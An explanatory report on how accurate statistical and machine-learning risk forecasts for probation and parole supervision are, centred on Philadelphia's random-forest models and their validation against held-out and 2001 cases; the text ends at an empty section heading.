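# Algorithmic risk forecasts for probation and parole supervision: how accurate they are compared with earlier practice

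## How supervision levels were set before, and how a forecast is scored

Probation and parole agencies supervise people convicted of crimes who live in the community. They must decide how closely to supervise each person, and many now base that decision partly on a risk forecast, a statistical prediction of what the person will be arrested for or charged with in a fixed period, such as the next two years. The oldest forecasts, from the 1920s, came from adding up points on a form. Newer ones come from machine learning, in which a computer program derives the rules from thousands of past cases. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department, the best-documented agency to use machine-learning forecasts, has assigned people to supervision with them since 2009. Whether such forecasts improve on earlier practice depends on what that practice was and how one counts mistakes.

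### Probation, parole and supervision intensity

Probation is a court sentence served in the community under supervision, usually instead of prison or jail. Parole is supervised release after part of a prison or jail term. People sentenced to federal prison since November 1987 serve a term of supervised release instead of parole, but official counts include supervised release under parole.

At the end of 2024, about 3,681,900 adults in the United States were on probation or parole, or 1 in 73 adult residents. *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024* (Kaeble, 2026), the official count from the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, reports 3,030,500 on probation and 663,800 on parole, with about 12,000 on both. Among comparable agencies, the total fell by 24% in ten years. These figures are uncertain because agencies report voluntarily and the bureau estimates what they leave out.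 The Prison Policy Initiative (2026), a research and advocacy group, corrected the official data and found that many states have had more people on probation than they reported.

Among people who left probation in 2024 and whose type of exit the bureau knows, 58% completed their term and 18% went to prison or jail. For parole, the shares were 62% and 29%.

Supervision intensity means how much contact and control a person is under: office visits, home visits, drug tests and the size of the officer's caseload. *Classification for Caseload Management and Staff Deployment in Wisconsin* (Baird, 1977) described the three levels Wisconsin had adopted. Officers had to meet people on maximum supervision face to face at least twice a month, those on medium supervision once a month, and those on minimum supervision once every three months. After timing its officers at work, the state proposed to budget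 3 hours a month for a maximum case, an hour and a half for a medium one and 45 minutes for a minimum one. After leave, training and paperwork, an officer had about 115 hours a month for such work, enough for 38 maximum cases, 77 medium ones or 153 minimum ones.

Each person on maximum supervision takes as much officer time as four people on minimum supervision. An agency with a fixed staff cannot supervise everyone closely, and any rule for dividing officers' hours favours some people over others.

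### One rule for everybody

The simplest rule gives everyone the same supervision. Philadelphia largely did this before 2009, according to *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012). Barnes and Hyatt, criminologists from the University of Pennsylvania, built the city's forecasting models with its probation department. Most people met their officer in person once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, or about two and a half hours a year, whatever their offence or record. Judges sometimes ordered a particular amount or form of supervision, but usually they did not, and the person went into the general pool. The department had some tools for assessing risk and needs, but considered them too basic, cumbersome and inaccurate to use for setting supervision levels.

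Wisconsin had a similar rule before its three levels: one contact a month for every client.

Officers under uniform contact rules still had a great deal of discretion. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013), an article on the Philadelphia project, points out that two people with the same risk could be treated differently depending on their officer.

A uniform rule is hard to compare with a forecast because it contains no predictions. The nearest equivalent is to predict the same outcome for everyone, for instance that nobody will reoffend, and this benchmark is harder to beat than it sounds.

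### The judgement of officers, judges and boards

Most experienced officers sorted their caseloads anyway. Baird wrote that they did it by intuition, based on their own view of what a client needed and how likely the client was to reoffend. Their criteria probably varied as much as their experience, education and philosophy of the job. Baird objected mainly that nobody had tested their judgement and that an agency could not plan its staffing around it.

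The federal probation system required its officers to place each person under maximum, medium or minimum supervision. They had to consider the offence, the criminal record and social and personal background, but the system did not prescribe a method. *A Validation and Comparative Evaluation of Four Predictive Devices* (Eaglin and Lombard, 1982), a study for the federal courts' research centre, cited surveys from 1974 and 1977 on how officers chose the level. Officers' methods ranged from purely subjective assessment to statistical scales, and only a few offices had tried to check whether theirs worked.

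Judges and parole boards make decisions at other points. A judge chooses between probation and custody and can attach conditions. A parole board, where a state has one, chooses whom to release and when. All of them make predictions, whether or not they write them down, and researchers have since measured how well people predict. But unrecorded predictions can't be scored later, which is one reason there is much less evidence on earlier practice than on forecasts.

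### Points tables

The idea of replacing hunches with a statistical table is about a century old. In 1923 Hornell Hart proposed scoring parole candidates on items that seemed to be associated with success, and calculating the rate of parole violation for each score. The sociologist Ernest Burgess did this in 1928. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955), a review of the field's first three decades, describes the method.

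Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, in equal numbers from three Illinois prisons. He sorted them by how their parole had ended and by 21 items, among them type of offence, number of associates and nationality. Each item had several categories. If the people in a category had violated parole less often than parolees overall, everyone in that category got one point. Burgess added up each person's points, grouped people by score and calculated the violation rate in each group. His best-known table covers 1,000 men:

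| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

A parole board with a candidate on 13 points would read off a risk of about 9%.

Critics objected at once that the method gave every item the same weight. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck at Harvard built a rival table that weighted its items, but weighting made little difference. When George Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota cases both ways in 1931, the two sets of scores ranked people in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Lloyd Ohlin later found that 12 items predicted as well as Burgess's 21, and simple scales have been hard to improve on since.

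But they spread slowly. In 1955 Illinois was still the only state that kept such tables up to date and used them to choose people for parole. Wider use came in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*, a US Justice Department guide. The US Parole Commission adopted its Salient Factor Score in the early 1970s, and federal probation officers got a national points scale in January 1981.

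The ten items on Wisconsin's scale covered age at first conviction, earlier felony convictions, earlier periods of supervision and revocations (a revocation ends a person's probation or parole for breaking its terms), certain property offences, changes of address, time in work, alcohol, other drugs, and the client's attitude. The items and their weights came from statistical analysis, but anyone convicted of an assaultive offence went onto maximum supervision for at least six months, whatever the score. A second scale rated eleven kinds of need, such as help with unemployment or drug abuse, and the person got the higher of the two levels that the scales indicated. With a supervisor's permission, officers could depart from the result, which is called an override, and they did so in about 12% of cases. They scored each person again every six months, on a form that gave more weight to conduct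 under supervision.

Later questionnaires added circumstances that can change and that a programme might treat, and linked the answers to a case plan. The Council of State Governments Justice Center (2013) named three examples: COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool; the Ohio Risk Assessment System; and a Wisconsin risk and needs tool. An agency that replaces such a questionnaire with a forecast alone may gain accuracy but lose its guide to treatment, so a comparison of accuracy covers only part of what the questionnaire was for.

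### What a forecast must fix in advance

Every forecast, from Burgess's table to a machine-learning model, needs three decisions before anyone can build it or check it.

Every forecast has a starting moment, which might be the bail hearing, the sentence, release from prison or the first report to a probation officer. Barnes and Hyatt explain that the model may use anything that happened before that moment, and that anything afterwards is a possible outcome. A forecast made at the start of supervision therefore cannot use a drug test from the third month.

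The builder must also choose a time horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks. A long horizon forces the builder to rely on old cases. Barnes and Hyatt give the example of a parole board that sets out in 2012 to predict serious crime over ten years. It can learn only from people paroled in 2001 or earlier, because ten full years have not yet passed for anyone paroled later. Since then the economy, the board's guidelines and the records it keeps will have changed. Philadelphia chose a horizon of two years from the start of each new case.

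The last decision is which outcome to count, and it can change the results considerably. Burgess separated minor from major violations. About 28% of the 1,000 men in his table failed if both kinds are counted, but only about 17% if minor violations are excluded. In Wisconsin, the researchers tried absconding, rule violations, arrests, convictions and revocations as outcomes. A scale that predicts rule violations well may do poorly on violent crime, so a claim that a tool is "accurate" means little unless the reader knows which outcome it predicts.

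### Why the construction cases cannot be the test

A model's construction sample is the set of past cases used to build it. According to Eaglin and Lombard, the builder of a points scale starts with a large number of background facts, keeps the few that best predict the outcome and gives each a weight. The forecast for a new person is then based on the known outcomes of construction cases with similar scores.

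But the builder has chosen the items because they fit these particular cases. Suppose someone tests 200 items that have nothing to do with reoffending. By chance alone, about ten will pass the usual 5% significance test. A model that includes those ten will look good on the construction sample, but the coincidences it relies on will not recur in the next thousand people. Statisticians call this overfitting. The risk grows with a method's freedom to search for patterns, so it is greater with machine learning than it was with Burgess's single points.

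To guard against overfitting, the builder leaves some cases, called test data, out of construction and uses them only to check the forecasts. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) defines accuracy as performance on cases outside the construction sample. Random forests, a popular method, have a partial substitute for test data built in. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each built on a random part of the data, so one can judge every case using only the trees built without it. This out-of-bag estimate also guards against overfitting, but all the cases still come from the same agency and the same years.

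Early tables showed that this limitation is serious. In the 1930s Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934, and in that sample the violation rates rose steadily from the best scores to the worst. When Sanders scored 2,838 people released in the following six months, the rates no longer followed that steady pattern.

Illinois had a different problem, which was that its 1938 table overstated the risk of later parolees. Michael Hakeem compared 1,108 people paroled in 1939 and 1940 with the table's projected rates and found that they violated parole less often at every score level. Ohlin found the same with 8,013 later parolees. The table was built on the years 1925 to 1935, and conditions had changed since then. Ohlin's solution was to correct it every year, using the violations of people who had just finished their first year on parole. Detecting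 the problem required later cases, because a random set of held-out cases from the original years would not have revealed it.

### Scoring a forecast: an invented example

Imagine an agency that supervises 1,000 people, of whom 100 reoffend within two years. At the start its tool flagged 160 people as likely to reoffend, and 60 of those did. A confusion table sets forecasts against actual outcomes:

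| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 800 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the common measures except one come straight from these counts.

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.
- Overall accuracy is the share of forecasts that were right: 60 plus 800, or 86%.
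- Classification error takes people with a given actual outcome and asks what share the tool got wrong. It missed 40 of the 100 reoffenders, an error of 40%. It flagged 100 of the 900 others, an error of 11.1%. Many papers call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate.
- Forecasting error takes people with a given forecast and asks for what share it proved wrong. Of the 160 flagged people, 100 did not reoffend: 62.5%. Of the 840 others, 40 did: 4.8%.
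- The cost ratio is the number of overestimates of risk that an agency will accept to avoid one underestimate. Here there are 100 needless flags and 40 missed reoffenders, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

An officer with a new client needs to know the forecasting error, because the officer knows the forecast but not the outcome. Classification error matters more to someone asking how many future reoffenders the agency will have under close supervision. Baird reported that of 57 people in the Madison region whose probation or parole ended in revocation, 50 had been rated maximum risk, a classification error of 12%. The forecasting error also depends on how many people rated maximum risk went through the same months without a revocation. If there were a thousand, about 95% of the maximum-risk forecasts would have been wrong.

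Critics can accurately cite the invented table to show that nearly two thirds of the people the tool flags do not reoffend, and advocates can cite it to show that flagged people are almost eight times as likely to reoffend as those it does not flag (37.5% against 4.8%).

### Why overall accuracy misleads

An agency that flagged nobody would be right about 900 people out of 1,000, or 90%, which is higher than the tool's 86%. When few people reoffend, predicting that nobody will is nearly always correct but useless, because it identifies none of the people who do. Similarly, in the cases used to build Philadelphia's third model, forecasts of whether someone would be charged with a serious crime were right 86.5% of the time, while 90.3% of cases led to no such charge.

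The early researchers judged their tables against this benchmark. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan measured how far a table reduced errors below those of a blanket prediction. Schuessler reported, with some disappointment, that the average reduction across 22 published tables was 16%. Burgess's table shows why the reduction was small. Predicting success for all 1,000 men gives 285 errors. Predicting failure only for men with six points or fewer, the only two groups in which more than half violated, gives 243 errors, a reduction of 15%. Most of the men had scores in the middle, where the table was little help in predicting who would violate.

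Still, overall accuracy is a harsh way to judge a tool meant for supervision, because it treats every mistake as equally bad. Few agencies would agree that needlessly close supervision is as bad as a missed violent crime. Burgess's scores separated men with a 2% risk from men with a 70% risk, and an agency could make good use of that even if the scores barely changed the number of errors.

The comparison depends on how much worse a missed reoffender is than a needless flag. If a needless flag counts as one unit of harm and a missed reoffender as *c* units, the total harm in the invented example is 100 + 40*c* with the tool, 100*c* if nobody is flagged, and 900 if everybody is. The tool therefore does the least harm when *c* is between about 1.7 and 20. Overall accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad (*c* = 1), and at that value flagging nobody does less harm than using the tool.

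No statistical method can supply the right value of *c*. Barnes argued in the National Institute of Justice article that an agency's leaders have to choose the balance, because they must live with the errors. Needless flags take up officers' time. At Wisconsin's rates, moving 100 people from minimum to maximum supervision takes 225 more hours a month, nearly all the working time of two officers. Needless flags also burden the people supervised, who have more appointments and more occasions on which an officer may discover a broken rule.

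### Ranking people: the AUC

Many tools produce a score, and the agency chooses the cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank people, without depending on a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC for the invented example can be calculated by treating the flag as a score with two values. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. In 48,000 pairs only the reoffender has a flag, and in 4,000 only the non-reoffender does. The other 38,000 are ties, which count as half. That makes 67,000 out of 90,000, an AUC of 0.74. If the agency flags nobody, its accuracy is 90%, but every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as ranking people at random.

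This makes the AUC a fairer measure than overall accuracy when the outcome is rare, and most studies of risk tools report it. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a table that overstates everyone's risk, as the Illinois one did, can still have a good AUC. The AUC also doesn't reflect the base rate, because, as Berk and colleagues note, it depends on the true positive and false positive rates, which both start from the known outcome. The base rate does affect how often a prediction of failure is wrong. In their invented parole example, a tool misclassifies 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. When half the group fails, 40% of the tool's predictions of failure are wrong. If the number who fail doubles and nothing else changes, 25% are wrong.

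When the outcome is rarer, a much larger share of the people flagged are flagged wrongly. Suppose the tool in the first example kept the same error rates, and so its AUC of 0.74, but had to predict a crime that only 20 people in 1,000 commit. It would flag about 121 of the 1,000, and 109 of those flagged would never commit the crime.

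## Philadelphia's forecasts checked against held-out cases

### A model for murder

Philadelphia's first machine-learning model predicted only whether someone would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years of starting supervision. In 2005 the probation department asked the University of Pennsylvania to identify the people under its supervision most likely to commit murder, so that it could concentrate staff and services on them. *Forecasting Murder* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes the resulting model, a random forest. The researchers included attempts because a shooting victim's survival depends largely on luck and medical care.

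They had records of more than 60,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004. They built the model on a random sample of 30,000 and kept the rest as test data. Only 322 of the 30,000 cases led to such a charge, about 1.1%, so forecasting no homicide in every case would be right almost 99% of the time.

The department's managers judged that missing one future killer was about as bad as flagging ten people needlessly. The researchers built this 10-to-1 ratio into the forest by sampling homicide cases for each tree at more than their 1% share, so that the trees would forecast homicide more often. They adjusted the sampling until the forest made about ten needless flags for each killer it missed.

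The test data gave these results:

| | Charged | Not charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 | 2,340 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 | 30,850 |
| Total | 345 | 32,845 | 33,190 |

The model missed 57% of the people who later faced a charge and wrongly flagged 7% of everyone else. It made about 15 wrong flags for each correct one, but 6.3% of the people it flagged later faced a charge, compared with 0.6% of those it did not flag.

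*Forecasting Murder* puts the risk in the flagged group at a little under 8 in 100 and calls this an eightfold improvement on the average. Its tables show a lower risk, with 7.2% of flags correct among the out-of-bag cases (137 of 1,901) and 6.3% in the test data, or six times the average. The higher figure appears to come from dividing 137 by the 1,764 wrong flags, which gives the odds of a charge rather than the share of flagged people who were charged.

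The researchers also tried logistic regression, a standard method that gives each predictor a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It flagged two of the 30,000 people, one of them correctly. *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* (2017), the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study for officials, reports that the forest identified 43% of homicide cases and the regression less than 1%. But the forest was built to count a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, while two flags in 30,000 is what one would expect from a regression with the usual cutoff, a predicted probability of 50%, which hardly anyone reaches when the average is 1%. A cutoff of about 9% would match the managers' 10-to-1 ratio and would have flagged more people. The comparison therefore shows that the ratio matters, but not how much the forest itself adds.

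The test data and the out-of-bag cases gave almost identical error rates, and the researchers saw no sign of overfitting. But both sets came from the same 30 months, so the agreement doesn't show how well the model would work in other years.

### Three risk classes

A forecast of murder alone was a poor basis for supervising everybody. It put people who would go on to commit robbery, rape or aggravated assault in the lower of its two classes. When Barnes and Hyatt began work on a system to assess every new arrival, the department asked them to count these crimes as well. They settled on three classes, all with a horizon of two years from the start of the case:

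- High risk: at least one charge for a serious crime, meaning murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime.
- Moderate risk: new charges, but none for a serious crime.
- Low risk: no new charges of any kind.

The system makes a forecast for each case, not for each person. Someone who starts three probation cases within 16 months gets three forecasts, which overlap in time and may differ.

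The researchers used only records that the department's software could read immediately, because intake workers needed the forecast while the person was still there. The software took 10 to 15 seconds. Using only these records excluded some promising information from other city departments, such as employment, foster care, and childhood abuse or neglect. It also meant that the system counted only crimes in Philadelphia, both as predictors and as outcomes. Barnes and Hyatt warn that someone who is dangerous outside the city could easily get a low-risk forecast. In tests, though, adding records from elsewhere did not noticeably improve accuracy.

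The developers of the Philadelphia models counted charges instead of convictions, although the department answers to judges and would have had reason to prefer convictions. They thought charges held more information about a person's past, because plea bargains and trials remove some of it. Every accuracy figure for these models therefore measures how well they predict criminal charges in that city.

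### How the trees vote

The department put three models into daily use. Barnes and Hyatt call them A, B and C, and follow a case through one of the 500 trees in Model C to show how a random forest reaches its forecast.

To build a tree, the software takes a random sample of the construction cases and makes cuts that separate them by outcome. For each cut, it picks three of the model's 12 predictors at random and uses the one that separates the outcomes best. The first cut in this tree was on the age at which a person first faced an adult charge for a violent crime. People charged before the age of 25.95 went to one side, and everyone else, including people who had never faced such a charge, went to the other.

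The software then cuts each group again, drawing a new set of three predictors each time. After five cuts along one path, 253 cases remained, about 0.2% of the sample. Of these, 89 had led to a serious charge, 98 to other charges and 66 to none, so the group was still mixed. Further cuts used zip code, age at first juvenile charge, time since the last serious charge, days in jail and current age. The path ended in two groups of three cases each. A new case gets a vote for moderate risk if it lands in one group and for high risk if it lands in the other.

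Three past cases are a weak basis for a forecast, so the method averages across trees. Each tree starts from a different random sample and tries different predictors, so the trees make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. The forecast is the class with the most votes from the trees. If two classes tie, the software assigns the higher-risk one.

Each tree leaves out about a third of the construction cases, so the out-of-bag estimate for each case uses the votes of well over a hundred trees.

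### Models A, B and C

The models differ in size, in the years they draw on and in their predictors.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | March 2009 | April 2010 | November 2011 |
| Start dates of construction cases | 2002–2005 | 2002–2006 | 2002–2007 |
| Construction cases | 50,000 | 50,000 | 119,988 |
| Predictors | 34 | 48 | 12 |
| Decision points | 4.57 million | 1.20 million | 8.74 million |

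Models A and B were each built from a random sample of 50,000 of the department's new cases in those years. Model B added juvenile records, which the department had obtained from other agencies after officers complained about forecasts that left out information the officers had. Model C used every available case but only the most influential predictors, plus a few the department wanted for other reasons.

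The model's most useful predictor overall was the number of earlier stays in the county jails. The researchers measured each predictor's usefulness by replacing its values with random numbers and recording how far accuracy fell. Replacing the values for jail stays reduced accuracy by between 4% and 5%. The next most useful predictors were zip code, time since the last serious charge, current age and age at the first adult charge. For high-risk forecasts alone, current age was the most useful predictor, and replacing its values reduced accuracy by more than 11%.

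The chance of a high-risk forecast is greatest for the youngest people and falls fast with age at first. It is about the same at 27 as at 40, and close to zero from 50. A forest learns this curve from the data, whereas a points scale can reproduce it only if its designer puts the steps in the right places.

Three of the 12 predictors contributed little: age at the first juvenile charge, the number of serious charges in the current case, and earlier charges for sexual crimes. The department's leaders wanted them included because they expected judges and others to ask why the model ignored such things. A weak predictor does little harm in a random forest because the software rarely uses it to split the data.

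Zip code is the most disputed predictor. Models A and B used census figures for each person's zip code, such as average household income and house value. By 2011 those figures, from the 2000 census, were out of date, so Model C used the zip code itself. It had a separate category for each of the 29 zip codes where most of the department's clients lived, one for the rest of the city and one for everywhere else. Model C forecast high risk for more than a quarter of cases from 19143, in the southern part of West Philadelphia. Areas with more probationers did not necessarily have a larger share of high-risk forecasts. Among the 29 zip codes, the share was lowest in 19133, north of Temple University's main campus, which had more new probation cases per resident than any other area in the city.

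The National Institute of Justice article on the project reports the objection that zip code can stand in for race in a city as segregated as Philadelphia. The murder model had included race directly, and its builders found that removing it would raise forecasting error by 2%. City & State PA (2016) reported that the department was still using a program that Richard Berk, the statistician behind Philadelphia's forests, had helped to develop. The program covered about 45,000 probationers. Berk was by then working on a separate tool for pre-trial decisions and expected it to leave out race and probably zip code. He said leaving them out would cause more errors in both directions, and that the decision was political.

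### How staffing set the cost ratio

Before the researchers could build a live model, the department had to decide how many people it could supervise closely. After weeks of studying caseloads and staff numbers, its leaders concluded that they could classify at most about 15% of cases as high risk, with 25% to 30% moderate and the remaining 55% to 60% low.

They also had to give a cost ratio for high-risk forecasts, and their first answer was again 10 to 1. The model built on that ratio put far more people in the high-risk class than the department could manage, and most of them did not go on to commit a serious crime. In the National Institute of Justice article, Barnes recalled the sort of objection practitioners raised at such meetings, that they could not have 35% of their caseload on high-risk supervision. The ratio came down after several more attempts. Model C's out-of-bag results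 show 11,700 needless high-risk forecasts and 4,468 missed serious offenders, a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

With forecasts of this quality, the department could meet its original ratio of 10 needless flags to each missed case only by flagging many more people. In any confusion table, the needless flags minus the missed cases equal the number of people flagged minus the number who reoffend. Model C flagged 18,812 cases, and 11,580 cases in all led to a serious charge, a difference of 7,232. To reach 10 to 1 with the same number of flags, the model could have missed only about 800 serious offenders, so it would have had to identify 93% of them instead of the 61% it did identify.

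The figure of 2.6 therefore reflects the department's staffing at least as much as its leaders' view of the two errors. The leaders still thought missing a serious offender was much worse than flagging someone needlessly, but they had too few officers to act fully on that view.

The staffing limit also influenced what counted as a serious crime. Adding burglary and simple assault to the list, or extending the horizon from two years to five, would have enlarged the group of actual serious offenders. With a five-year horizon, that group alone would have exceeded 15% of cases. A model that kept to the limit would then have had to miss more serious offenders than the number of people it flagged needlessly, which the department's leaders would not accept.

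The department later found that it could accept slightly more high-risk forecasts. Many of them concerned people who were already on high-risk supervision and so added nothing to the workload. Slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was also in custody on any given day, awaiting trial or serving a sentence. When Barnes and Hyatt applied all three models to the same set of older cases, the share forecast as high risk rose from 12.0% with Model A to 14.9% with Model C.

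### Model C on two sets of cases

That older set consists of the 15,088 cases that began in 2001. None of the models was built with these cases, so they are a more independent test than the out-of-bag estimate. Because the department still supervised nearly everyone alike in those years, the forecasts could not have changed the outcomes they predicted.

The table sets Model C's forecasts against what happened, first for the out-of-bag cases and then for the 2001 cohort.

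| Forecast | Out-of-bag: serious charge | Out-of-bag: other charge | Out-of-bag: no charge | 2001: serious charge | 2001: other charge | 2001: no charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,112 | 4,553 | 7,147 | 472 | 763 | 1,018 |
| Moderate | 2,248 | 23,000 | 14,867 | 435 | 1,627 | 1,899 |
| Low | 2,220 | 9,601 | 49,187 | 443 | 1,809 | 6,622 |
| Total | 11,580 | 37,154 | 71,201 | 1,350 | 4,199 | 9,539 |

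The main measures follow from these counts:

| | Out-of-bag | 2001 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were right | 66.1% | 57.8% |
| Right if everyone is called low risk | 59.4% | 63.2% |
| High-risk forecasts that came true | 37.8% | 20.9% |
| Moderate-risk forecasts that came true | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Low-risk forecasts that came true | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| Serious offenders forecast as high risk | 61.4% | 35.0% |

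Model C clearly beats forecasting low risk for everyone when tested on out-of-bag cases, but does worse by more than five percentage points in the 2001 cohort. The drop is largest for serious crime, which mattered most to the department. Of the people in the cohort who were later charged with a serious crime, nearly as many had been forecast as low risk (443) as high risk (472).

The models' ability to rank people also fell, but less sharply. If the three classes are used as a score, the AUC for serious crime calculated from the counts is 0.77 out-of-bag and 0.67 in the 2001 cohort.

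Even in the cohort, Model C underestimated the risk in fewer cases than calling everyone low risk would have, 2,687 rather than 5,549. However, it overestimated the risk in 3,680 cases, or about 1.3 for each of the 2,862 underestimates it would have avoided. The model is therefore the better choice for an agency that considers an underestimate twice as bad as an overestimate, but not for one that considers them equally bad.

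That calculation gives a missed robbery the same weight as a missed shoplifting charge. For serious crime alone, one can compare the model with random selection. Model C marked 2,253 cases in the cohort as high risk, and 472 of them led to a serious charge. The same number of cases drawn at random would have included about 200 that did. The model therefore found only 2.3 times as many serious offenders in the cohort as a random draw would have, compared with almost four times as many out-of-bag.

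### "13 times more likely"

Barnes and Hyatt write that people forecast as high-risk are more than 13 times more likely to commit a serious crime within two years than people forecast as moderate- or low-risk. The National Institute of Justice article repeats this figure and the 66% accuracy rate. It mentions the 2001 cohort but omits that cohort's accuracy figures.

The 13 is an odds ratio. In the out-of-bag cases, 7,112 high-risk forecasts came true and 11,700 did not, which gives odds of 0.61. Among all other forecasts, 4,468 cases led to a serious charge and 96,655 did not, which gives odds of 0.046. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 13.1.

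The "13 times more likely" figure is an odds ratio, though most readers will take it as a ratio of risks. Among high-risk clients, 37.8% faced a serious charge, compared with 4.4% of the rest, so their risk was 8.6 times as high. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of risks, and the gap widens as the outcome becomes more common. In the independent 2001 cohort, the shares were 20.9% and 6.8%, a ratio of 3.1. An officer who expected high-risk clients in that cohort to have 13 times the risk of the rest would overestimate the ratio by a factor of four.

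### Why the accuracy fell

Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the fall may come from slight differences between the two sets of cases. In the 2001 cohort, 8.9% of cases led to a serious charge, compared with 9.7% of the construction cases, and 36.8% led to any new charge, compared with 40.6%.

The published counts can be used to test this explanation. If Model C had had the same error rates for each outcome in the cohort as it did out-of-bag, and only the mix of outcomes had changed, its accuracy would have risen slightly, to 66.4%, because the model is most accurate for people who face no new charge and the cohort had more of them. The share of high-risk forecasts that came true would have fallen from 37.8% to 36.0%. It actually fell to 20.9%, so the different base rates account for very little of the drop.

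Another proposed explanation is the cost ratio, which shifted towards caution with each new model. This could explain why Model C was right less often in the cohort than Model A (57.8% against 60.5%), since a more cautious model makes more overestimates. But it cannot explain the difference between Model C's two results, because both come from the same model with the same cost ratio.

Their remaining point, that cases from 2001 may not represent later probationers, is harder to dismiss. The department took on 15,088 new cases in 2001 and 25,335 in 2007, and this growth may have changed who was on probation and for what.

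Another explanation, inferred from the published figures and not a finding of Barnes and Hyatt, is that trees may have been tested on people whose other cases were used to build them. Model C's 119,988 construction cases came from 71,976 people, more than a third of whom had more than one case. The description of the method suggests that the software held out cases at random, regardless of whose they were. A tree could therefore leave out one of a person's cases and include another that is almost identical. Someone who starts two probation cases in the same month has the same age, zip code, jail record and age at first charge in both, and a robbery charge the next year counts as the outcome of both. A tree that keeps splitting its data until three cases are left can isolate such a person, and its vote on the held-out case then repeats an outcome already in its data.

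Statisticians know the problem from medical data with several samples per patient. *An Introspective Comparison of Random Forest-Based Classifiers for the Analysis of Cluster-Correlated Data* presents a version of the random forest that draws whole subjects instead of single records. According to the paper, drawing single records may expose an individual tree to every subject, so that no subject is truly held out.

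If this is what happened in Philadelphia, the models with the most detailed trees should have lost the most accuracy in the cohort, because they can isolate individuals most easily. They did:

| | Decision points | Accuracy, out-of-bag | Accuracy, 2001 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 1.20 million | 59.7% | 60.0% |
| Model A | 4.57 million | 67.4% | 60.5% |
| Model C | 8.74 million | 66.1% | 57.8% |

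Model B's out-of-bag estimate almost exactly matched its accuracy on the 2001 cases, even though those cases were just as old for Model B as for the other two models. If the cohort were simply unusual, Model B's estimate should have been off too. But there are only three models, and Model B also differed in its predictors and in how it weighted different errors, so the pattern supports the inference without proving it.

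Out-of-bag estimates can also make a random forest look worse than it is. Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found this bias especially with few cases and many predictors. It is unlikely to have affected Model C, which had about 120,000 cases and 12 predictors, and whose estimate was too favourable.

Someone with access to the records could settle the matter by rebuilding Model C and holding out all of a person's cases together. The same check would be useful for the murder model. Its data covered about 60,000 cases that began within 30 months, but Barnes and Hyatt counted only 48,529 people among four years of new cases, so some people probably had cases in both random halves of the data.

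Until then, the 2001 figures are the safer guide to how well Model C forecasts, because new clients' outcomes also cannot have been used to build the trees. These figures may still slightly overstate the model's accuracy, since some people on probation in 2001 must have returned between 2002 and 2007 and so entered the construction data.

### Eight years later

Old cases have one advantage, which is that researchers can follow them for a long time. Barnes and Hyatt traced the 2001 cohort for eight years and recorded the share of each class that had faced a serious charge:

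| Model C's forecast | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21% | 36% | 45% |
| Moderate | 11% | 20% | 27% |
| Low | 5% | 10% | 14% |

They argue that many of the people who appeared to be false positives did commit a serious crime, but later than the model had forecast.

After two years, 79% of the high-risk forecasts had proved wrong, but some of them were only early. Over the next six years, another 24% of the high-risk group faced a serious charge, which is about three in ten of the false positives. The other seven in ten, more than half of the high-risk group, still had no serious charge after eight years.

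A longer follow-up makes any forecast of crime look better, because more people in every class reoffend. Barnes and Hyatt emphasise that the gap between the high-risk and low-risk groups' reoffending rates widened from 16 percentage points to 31. The ratio between those rates, however, fell from about four to about three. The forecasts kept much of their value over eight years, but they did not get better at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk people.

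For supervision, it also matters whether a crime happens in the first year or the sixth. Most of these probation cases had ended long before the eighth year. Close supervision at the start could have prevented a crime committed after probation ended only if its effect outlasted the supervision.

The model separated people less well when the researchers counted every kind of offence. More than 80% of both the high-risk and moderate-risk groups faced a new charge within eight years, at nearly the same pace. The high-risk group accumulated 55% more charges per case than the moderate-risk group, although the model was not designed to predict the number of charges. More than half of the low-risk group also faced a new charge within eight years, though a serious charge was unlikely.

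## Measuring the gain over earlier practice

Tests on held-out cases show how often a forecast is right, but an agency choosing between methods also needs to know how often its old method was right. In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) find that among people forecast to stay free of arrest, the share of wrong forecasts falls from 41% under earlier practice to 19% with an algorithm. But nobody had recorded the earlier forecasts, so the 41% depends on an assumption about what judges were thinking.

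### The algorithm and its test

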